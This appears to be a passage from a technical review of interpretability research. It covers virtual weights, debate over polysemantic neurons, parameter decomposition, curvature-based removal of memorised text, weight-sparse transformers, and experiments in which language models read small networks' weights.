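The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little harm to predictions, because other parts of the model make "utions" much less likely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness removes it from the top of the list and moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which is the more common of the two continuations.

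The way the model arrives at "E" suggests that a reader may not find one weight responsible for an answer. When each component's scores are summed over all its weights, the direct path from the input scores "Mrs" highest, the attention heads score "ely" highest, and the MLP block scores "ATION" highest. The model outputs "E" because all three give it a fairly high score. A model could repeat a wrong answer for the same reason, even if no single component scores that answer highest.

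### Big weights that do help, and big weights that cancel

Some large virtual weights are meaningful and others are misleading, and a reader cannot tell which from a list of the largest weights alone. One transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights towards the Chinese full stop and the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters, and these weights lower the loss. Another feature responds mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are towards Arabic script.

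A feature for line breaks in program code is even more confusing. It is strongly active only on the newline token, yet its weight from that token is small. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but Turner and colleagues found that the attention heads send an almost exactly opposite position signal, so the two add up to roughly a constant. A set of negative weights distinguishes newlines from other blank space. Attention to surrounding words such as "public" pushes the feature up on all kinds of blank tokens, and the negative weights keep it off for those that aren't newlines. The largest weights don't reveal this, and looking at one path at a time would suggest that the feature tracks position.

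### How much of the table is noise

Once each weight has an effectiveness score, a researcher can delete the least effective ones and measure how much the model's loss on new text increases. The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
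| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

A rise of 0.07 nats in loss, which Turner and colleagues round up to 0.1 in their introduction, typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 7 percent. Deleting the smallest virtual weights instead did more damage at every level of deletion, which confirms that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. But when only 1 percent of the weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

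Interference accounts for only part of the difficulty, because many of the weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent lowered the loss on average. Some of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but there are still tens of millions of helpful weights by a strict count, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only the most helpful weights needed to preserve 90 percent of the total benefit would still leave an estimated 8 million, or 2.4 percent of the table. This estimate treats the weights as acting separately, and Turner and colleagues warn that removing many at once could have other effects.

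The harmful weights are numerous but weak. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the others, and the most effective weights were almost all helpful. This suggests starting an investigation of a recurring error with the effective weights. They can still cause the error, since a weight that lowers the loss on average can raise it on a particular question, as the weights behind "keep … in bay" presumably do.

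Both scores take a lot of computation. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness over 537 million tokens and say that their methods do not scale well to the largest models. Researchers also can't simply delete an interference weight from the original network, because it exists only as a product of matrices, and changing those matrices would also change thousands of other virtual weights.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

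Researchers have mostly responded to polysemantic neurons by training a second model, such as a transcoder, to replace them with cleaner units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this second model is largely unnecessary. He had helped establish the older view while at OpenAI, and he calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

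Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

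Cammarata's alternative to superposition is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. Under superposition, a network short of space combines things that rarely occur together, related or not. If a neuron formed by recursive generalisation instead, a path of similar steps should connect the things it detects.

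When he improved the architecture in ways that have become standard since InceptionV1, keeping the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He and his colleagues had originally found almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes to test what happens when a network has less room. Neurons in the smaller versions had broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would suggest. This is his strongest evidence because it varies network size, the supposed cause, but it comes from image models.

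### Why 1.7 percent and 90 percent don't compare

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one side of a neuron's range, since a gated neuron can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, have one main meaning.

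The figure of 1.7 percent comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. The project used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored how well the predictions matched the real activations. About 5,200 neurons scored above 0.7.

| Figure | Model and sample | What counts as a success |
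|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, all neurons | An explanation predicts the activations well enough |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | One pole of the neuron has one main job |

The 1.7 and 90 percent figures come from different models, units and tests. Comparing the two GPT-2 XL figures removes the difference in models but not in tests. An easily interpretable neuron could fail the 2023 test because GPT-4 explained it poorly or predicted its activations badly from a good explanation. "Detects V shapes" might also be a fair summary of a neuron and still predict its activations badly. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, at about four percentage points for a sample of 500. A proper comparison would run the old scoring test on the new explanations.

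Counting poles also makes success easier, because a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side counts as two clean poles, although most people would call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay a solid contribution but agrees that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

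### The replies

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the first author of the modular-addition study in the previous section, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that labeling each neuron correctly wouldn't guarantee that researchers had found everything the neurons do together. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

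Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher assessments. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because researchers can know what makes a neuron fire without knowing how its output combines with thousands of others to produce an answer.

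Some of the loudest praise came from OpenAI employees. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* later reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. The employees' praise should therefore probably count for less than criticism from people with no such connection.

The technical paper that the essay promised appeared on 10 November 2026 and makes a more careful claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its MLP units for each token. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but argue that a neuron's strong activations serve a small number of purposes, or "modes", which researchers can tell apart by tracing what drives the neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons have a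 single mode or one that far outweighs the rest.

In one experiment, removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. This supports concentrating on strong activations, but the increase is an average over a lot of text. Removing many small contributions could matter much more for a particular answer that is nearly tied with another.

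The paper also tests descriptions by how well they predict a neuron's activations, which answers part of the complaint about loose definitions. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. From the description alone, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison was with random text, and passages about Colorado, say, shouldn't be hard to distinguish from random ones. In a more demanding test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these simulated ones recovered 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

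### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

If Cammarata is right about neurons, networks are easier to read, but virtual weights are still a problem. The weight from "IN" to "utions" runs directly from a token to a logit and involves no neuron. Neurons also have to communicate through a stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers. Pairing every neuron with every neuron in a later layer gives about 46 billion virtual weights, roughly 30 for each of the model's 1.5 billion parameters. Most of them must be side effects of training, and even with good labels at both ends of a connection, we can't tell whether the model uses it.

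Turner and colleagues suspect that better scores for individual weights won't help much more, and that we need different units instead. For instance, their small model might look far simpler when described in terms of languages and parts of speech than in terms of 4,096 separate tokens. Parameter decomposition is a way to look for such units in the weights themselves, though Turner and colleagues expect interference between its parts too.

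## Splitting the weights into parts that each do one job

Parameter decomposition tries to write a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, only a few of which the model needs for any one input. This constraint is needed because a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, most of which reveal nothing. The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

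### One matrix, two ways to split it

The terms of the sum are rank-one matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents. Each consists of a read vector *v* and a write vector *u*. It measures how much of *v* the input contains and writes *u*, scaled by that amount:

```
(u vᵀ) x  =  (v · x) u
```

This is what an MLP neuron does, minus the ReLU. For an example, take the toy copying head with the names Anna, Ben and Cara, whose output-value product doubles every vector. Here are two ways to split that matrix, where e stands for the vector of a name:

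```
by axis:   [ 2  0 ]  =  [ 2  0 ]  +  [ 0  0 ]
           [ 0  2 ]     [ 0  0 ]     [ 0  2 ]

by name:   [ 2  0 ]  =  4/3 · ( e_Anna e_Annaᵀ + e_Ben e_Benᵀ + e_Cara e_Caraᵀ )
           [ 0  2 ]
```

Both sums are exact. In the split by axis, Anna needs only one part because she lies on an axis, but Ben and Cara need both. The split by name gives each name its own part. That makes three parts, which is more than a two-by-two matrix requires, but VPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

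The names overlap, so the parts for Ben and Cara also affect the output when the input is Anna. If only Anna's part is kept, Anna's lead over the other two names falls from 3 logits to 2. Whether the other parts count as necessary for Anna depends on how closely the output must match the original. The same difficulty comes up in real models.

### How the method finds the parts

VPD leaves the original model alone and trains two other things. One is the set of read and write vectors. The other is a separate neural network that looks at the model's activations and gives every part an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 0 amounts to a claim that someone could remove the part at that token, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. To test such claims, the training procedure multiplies each part by a number called a mask:

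```
Δ   =  W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ
W'  =  Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ  +  m_Δ Δ        importance of c  ≤  m_c  ≤  1
```

Δ is what remains of the weights after subtracting the sum of the parts, and its importance is always 0. A part with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The procedure runs the model with the masked matrices and measures how much the output probabilities change. Training then minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

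| Loss term | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under randomly drawn masks | Parts marked unimportant really are dispensable |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes under the most damaging masks that a search can find | The same, for combinations that random draws would miss |
| Importance | High importance values | Few parts per token |
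| Frequency | Parts that are important on many tokens | Parts with a single job |
| Leftover | A large Δ | Parts that add up to the original weights |

The frequency term encourages splitting parts that do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that some parts did one thing when the input pointed along the read vector and another when it pointed the opposite way, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty for a part that is important on 1,000 tokens is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. For two parts that are important on 500 tokens each, the total is about 8,970, so splitting lowers the penalty.

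A simpler test, removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once and checking that the output stays the same, is too weak because it can miss parts whose effects cancel. For example, in the Impressionists sentence, part A might raise the lead of "have" over "has" by 4 logits while part B lowers it by 4.

| Parts present | Lead of "have" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 |
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 6 |
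| B only | −2 |

Removing both parts changes nothing, so the pair is redundant. A decomposition in which both parts count as unimportant would therefore pass the simple test, even though removing A alone changes the model's answer to "has". VPD's masks include the case where A is off and B is on, so training has to raise both parts' importance.

A lookup table would also pass the simple test. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine someone inventing a separate part for each training text, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text, plus one last part that makes the sum come out right. Keeping only the part for the current text reproduces the output perfectly. But someone could build the whole table without looking inside the model, so using it to explain a recurring answer would just restate the answer. Under VPD, the masks would also switch on some of the parts for other texts, which would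 ruin the output.

### What the parts of a small model look like

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. They allowed for 38,912 parts. The decomposition used about 10,000 of these, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at a given token.

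| What they ran | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Parts at random permitted strengths | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The difference between a loss of 2.94 and 2.71 is substantial, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training. The decomposition also does much worse when the search for damaging masks runs longer. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved, was 0.8 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. By then the masked model's predictions bore little resemblance to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust than this, but not completely robust, because overlapping parts always slightly affect one another's outputs. A long enough search can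 combine many of these small effects into a large change.

When VPD and transcoders each replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. This held for all three ways of counting active parts. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match one layer at a time. When all the methods were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer did better, though transcoders did worse than VPD when tested on an objective they hadn't been trained on.

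A more convincing difference is in how the number of parts each method uses changes with its capacity. With a dictionary eight times as large, the transcoders used roughly eight times as many features, since they split broad features into narrower ones. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts over an eightfold range of capacity, which suggests that its number reflects something about the model and not just the method's settings.

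### Attention that extends over several heads

Most of the query and key parts in this model had weights in all six heads of their layer, although researchers usually treat the attention head as the unit of attention. In the second layer, one query part and one key part, each important on more than 96 percent of tokens, together made the heads attend to the last few tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong, while removing any other query part had no visible effect. An experimenter who ablated only the head that attends most to the previous token would have missed much of the mechanism.

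Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and pairs with a key part for the word "it". Together they connect "is" to a preceding "it", which helps the model distinguish "it is unusual" from "she is unusual". But they also connect verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This fault is visible in the weights, like the table entries that produced "keep … in bay", although Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace it to a wrong prediction.

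### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that could produce this answer on their own and found six. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other two recognise "lost" as a verb and raise the logits of pronouns. With only these six running, the probability of "her" rose to 90 percent. The same six parts also worked for "The lady lost".

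The six parts fail the stricter test, so they aren't a complete explanation. When a search chose damaging strengths for all the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05 percent. When the selected set was required to withstand such a search, it grew to 150 parts and kept the probability at 44 percent in the worst case. The six parts are enough to favour "her", but they can't suppress the computations elsewhere in the network that favour other words.

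The same thing could easily happen with a recurring error. A researcher might correctly identify six parts that produce "have" after "the Impressionists" without learning why they outweigh the parts that make "has" more likely. One of the six parts for "her" does seem decisive, since removing it from the full model changed the top prediction to "his". But the 150-part set is too complicated for Bushnaq and colleagues to explain in full. For "The prince lost", they found a set of 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the set for the princess.

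### Rewriting one part by hand

If a part has one job, changing its write vector should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part in the third layer that responds to the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with one that favours the token "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. Editing the embedding of the colon wouldn't have worked, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

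The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to achieve the same goal with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a matrix. Trained on 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They say they picked this behaviour because a few parts seemed devoted to it, so it's unclear how many other behaviours could be edited this way.

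The largest model in the study has less than a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. The training procedure runs the entire model many times under different masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues list better scaling as future work.

### Tying each part to a feature

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai proposed a method that takes less compute in *Weights Read and Write Features*. It also splits a matrix into rank-one parts, but it pairs each part with a feature of the model's activations, and the part is active only when that feature is. The method trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the later layers.

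Cao and colleagues compared their method with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. In the test below, a language model gets four examples on which one part is active and one example on which a different part is active, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
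| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD with the local training signal added | 43% | 25% | 24% |

They also deleted the parts that most affected a chosen feature. On Qwen-3-8B, the damage was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random parts. With VPD's parts, the figure was 0.9, no better than chance.

Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves and on single matrices, whereas its inventors had trained it on a whole network, so these results don't show that VPD fails on large models in general. The new method is also much less strict than VPD. Its training objective doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights or to survive arbitrary combinations of ablations. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's terms for these requirements and mostly got mixed or worse results. The new method's parts are therefore easier to interpret than VPD's, but there is less reason to think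 the model computes with them.

Some evidence that it does comes from GPT-2 small, the only model decomposed completely, into 442,368 parts across 72 matrices. Earlier researchers had mapped a circuit in this model that picks the right name when a sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of them. Without any information about that circuit, the method found parts matching its known steps, and removing one query-key pair largely switched off the attention pattern that the circuit depends on. Some parts were too coarse, such as one for "token following a name" when the circuit has to distinguish between names. For Qwen-3-8B, the decomposition covers only one matrix.

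### Sorting weights by how many texts share them

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) make a coarser split of a weight matrix, between parts used for many different texts and parts used for only a few. They tell the two apart by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

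Earlier studies had found high curvature around memorised texts, because reciting a passage exactly depends on precise weights. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many texts reverses this, so the directions in the weights used for recitation are the flat ones. Suppose one direction is used only to recite a particular speech. Its curvature is 100 on that speech and 0 on 999 other texts, so its average is 0.1. Another direction, which helps with grammar, might have a curvature of 1 on every text, so its average is 1.

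Computing curvature exactly would require a table with an entry for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two small tables per matrix:

```
A = average of a aᵀ     a = activations entering the matrix     eigenvectors v_j, eigenvalues μ_j
G = average of g gᵀ     g = gradients of the loss at its output eigenvectors u_i, eigenvalues λ_i

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ     C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j     curvature of part ij ≈ λ_i μ_j
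```

The parts are rank-one again, with *v* as the read vector and *u* as the write vector, but here they are computed from a formula rather than learned in training. A part has high curvature if inputs often contain its read vector and the loss is sensitive to its write vector. If G had eigenvalues of 8 and 2 and A had eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the four parts would have curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2.

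The researchers collected these averages over about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. For two of the MLP matrices in three of its later layers, they kept the parts with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. In the small example, this would keep only the part with a curvature of 72.

| Task | Share of original performance left |
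|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model could continue nearly all of a set of passages from its training data word for word for 48 tokens. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4 percent of them. The share of well-known historical quotations it could reproduce fell to 16.1 percent. Another method, which learns from a list of texts to forget, did about as well on the training passages, but the model could still reproduce 60 percent of the quotations. The curvature-based edit needs no such list, although the researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

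General damage to the model can't explain this pattern, because logical reasoning barely suffered. The edit did raise the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token) from 19.0 to 22.8. A cruder edit, which drops the smallest terms of a standard matrix factorisation and doesn't use the loss, did almost as well on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 1-billion-parameter version, the cruder edit left 40 percent of the quotations in place, compared with 28 percent for the first edit.

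### A right sum turned wrong

One math problem asks how many sheep three cities have together. The original model works out that they have 20, 80 and 160, adds these up and answers 260. The edited model writes the same reasoning up to "20 + 80 + 160" but then answers 220. In this case, the deleted weights were necessary for the addition but not for setting up the problem. Other answers changed more, so the separation between the two steps is unusually clear here.

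Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its sums, because a precise procedure for addition that few texts require would also show up as flat. Among facts, accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, moved by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78 percent.

The edit also corrected some answers. For example, it changed the model's answer to "False or not (True) and False" from True to False, which is correct. But the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as True in its working. So a correct answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit repaired the model's procedure.

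The clearest case of removing repeated wrong answers comes from image classifiers. The researchers trained one on a set of pictures in which 10 percent had random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. After training, it gave the memorised label for 82 percent of these pictures. The edit reduced this to 3.5 percent and raised the share given their true label from 11 to 67 percent. Apparently the classifier had learned enough from the other pictures to recognise most of these, but the memorised labels had been overriding that knowledge. A language model's recurring errors may not have the same structure, since few of them come from random labels.

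The method ranks weights by how widely the model uses them but doesn't describe what any of them do. If the edit eliminates a recurring answer, the answer probably relied on narrowly used weights, but those weights could hold a memorised sentence, a rare fact or part of a procedure for addition. Merullo and colleagues also expect memorised text to resurface if the model is trained further. Of the methods in this section, theirs is the closest to practical use on large models, because it needs only a pass over sample text to collect the averages and doesn't require training new parts. But a model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the edit covered only three layers.

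### Training a model with most weights at zero

The methods so far try to split an already trained model into parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained new language models in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and most of the virtual weights that caused problems for Turner and colleagues should never arise.

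The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance in a finished model, but it is a safer criterion during training because the rest of the network can adapt to each cut. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1 percent of the weights are left, and the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the study gives the share as about 1 in 1,000.

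To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues wrote a simple task and pruned the model until only the components responsible for that task remained. According to the DAIR.AI summary, they checked that the model could do the task with the circuit alone and couldn't do it without the circuit. The neurons in these circuits often correspond to natural concepts, with a few straightforward connections between them.

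Gao's post announcing the work adds that a circuit covers the whole task rather than one prompt, and that many circuits would fit on a whiteboard. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to behaviour that takes "a lot more than just two neurons and two attention channels". A circuit with only those four parts would be far easier to check than the 150 parts behind "her", but the tasks are also simpler, and the researchers chose them.

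*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicates the main results but also presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't compute the same thing as the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues would expect this, because they think any method that finds circuits by masking out the rest of the network, without searching for the most damaging masks, is likely to produce sets like their six parts for "her", which give the right answer too easily.

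At a given size, making a model's weights sparser simplifies its circuits but makes it less capable. Larger sparse models have smaller circuits at the same performance, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao calls these models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain a frontier model this way.

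Studying a sparse model also can't directly show why another model repeats an error, because the other model has different weights and may use a different procedure. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results on adapting their method to explain existing dense models. If that works on larger models, researchers wouldn't need to train a frontier system with sparse weights.

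## Language models as readers of other models' weights

The methods described so far mostly leave people to work out what a weight does. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a language model could do some of this work. They printed the weights of small neural networks as text and asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, what the networks did. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones, and they call all of this weight-space programming. A language model that could read weights reliably might be able to trace a recurring answer through a network too large for people to read.

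### What Astra had to work with

The post claims that language models can "natively read & write" weights, but its eight experiments gave Astra very different kinds of access. Kundu, who repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, describe the set-ups:

| Task | What Astra could use | Reported result |
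|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a network plays | Weights as text, no tools | 4 of 4 networks |
| Name the shape that an image generator draws | Weights as text, no tools | 3 of 3 networks |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | Weights as text, no tools | Car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs |
| Write game-playing networks | Rules and source code, no tools | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
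| Name the language of small text models and find their copying heads | Python on the weights | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, copying heads all found |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two models | Python on the weights, then attention patterns too | 0 of 4 attempts from weights, 3 of 3 pairs with attention patterns |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python and up to 50 batches of games | Beat a trained network of equal size |
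| Repair the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B | Python and runs of the model | Large gain on a maths test |

Goworek and colleagues report Matthew Honnibal's complaint that only three experiments used raw weights alone. He presumably means the first three rows, since the fourth had no trained weights to read. Every experiment on a language model involved code.

Using Python, Astra found the copying heads by multiplying weight matrices, a calculation that researchers do by hand. The method comes from Elhage and colleagues, and the MIT researchers had not mentioned it to Astra. Neel Nanda described this work as "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". Fazl Barez of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks Astra probably developed the ability only because it had trained on people's earlier experiments.

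### Seeing the board in the first layer

The game networks had an input that made them unusually easy to read. Each one received a 10-by-10 grid with separate channels for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt explained the channels. Every first-layer weight therefore belonged to a known square and a known kind of object. Training also leaves a trace of which squares were ever in use:

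```
change in the weight from input i to unit j   ∝   x_i · (error signal at unit j)
```

If no agent ever appears on a square, that input *x* is always zero and its weights keep their small starting values. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom row, so the agent channel's weights grow only in that row. Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code turn the first layer's weights into a heatmap on which people can see the paddle's row or the maze in Pac-Man for themselves.

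In the Turing Institute's replication, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 runs. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the answers depended on the weights. But shuffling also erases the heatmap, so the control can't show whether a model followed the computation from board to move or read only the layout.

Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games of their own and asked Astra about each one three times. The first was a version of Whac-A-Mole with nine holes. Astra found all nine and named the game every time. An earlier network had trained more briefly and used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six, which is good evidence that its answer came from the weights rather than a guess. But it wrongly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. The agent whacks them with the "do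 nothing" action.

In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs.

Astra did better in one run on the third game, a shooter whose agent never leaves the middle row. It pointed out that "up" and "down" had strong, specialised weights although the agent never moved up or down, and inferred that these actions must fire at targets. The other two runs missed this. Explaining why a model repeats an answer would require the same kind of inference, about how the network selects its output.

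### Familiar answers where the weights run out

Kundu's four Atari networks read the console's 128 bytes of memory rather than a picture, so their input has no spatial layout. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It picked out the bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to memory maps that it apparently remembered, such as one that places Breakout's ball at byte 99. It failed all five attempts on Ms. Pac-Man, where it again found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted them. Kundu describes finding the bytes as weight reading and naming them as recall.

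A network's shape alone sometimes misled Claude. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded them all to eight inputs and four outputs, so that their size wouldn't reveal the task. LunarLander, one of the four, has those dimensions, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. With a different padding, Claude named another benchmark of matching size in 21 of 28. In this second set, Claude was right in all seven responses that mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong in all the others.

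In the 15 runs on Kundu's small text models, Claude found the copying head every time, but it also named English as the training language every time, although ten of the runs concerned models trained on Python code or romanised Japanese. Its five correct answers are therefore not evidence that it read the language from the weights. Kundu had removed the token embeddings, so nothing in the remaining weights indicated which character was which. A copying head can still be detected from the matrix products, whatever the characters are. Astra identified the language in the original study, but it was a different model reading different networks.

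Claude also repeatedly gave "English" as a wrong answer, with a stated confidence of only 0.3 to 0.4. It seems to have defaulted to this answer when the weights were inconclusive. However, it recognised all ten of Kundu's untrained networks as untrained rather than inventing tasks for them.

A test on image classifiers more directly distinguishes structure found in the weights from remembered labels. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, had Claude Opus 5.5 read, without tools, classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photos in which outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the rest for animals. Claude found this division in the signs of the output weights and correctly named the collection. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and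 7. Claude found the new grouping but still named the classes in the standard order, so it misinterpreted every pair of classes it described.

Ahmed ran most conditions only once, but the result still suggests checking separately whether a reader has found a pattern and whether it has named the pattern correctly. Naming the pattern correctly should be easier in a complete language model, because every output corresponds to a word in the vocabulary.

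### From 353 weights to 3,457

Network size is another limit, at least without tools. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. They planted an artificial relationship between laboratory values and risk in some of the data and asked Astra to write a simple formula for what each network computed. They counted the relationship as recovered if the formula showed it in the right direction and with at least half its strength.

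| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator, with weights | Calculator, predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
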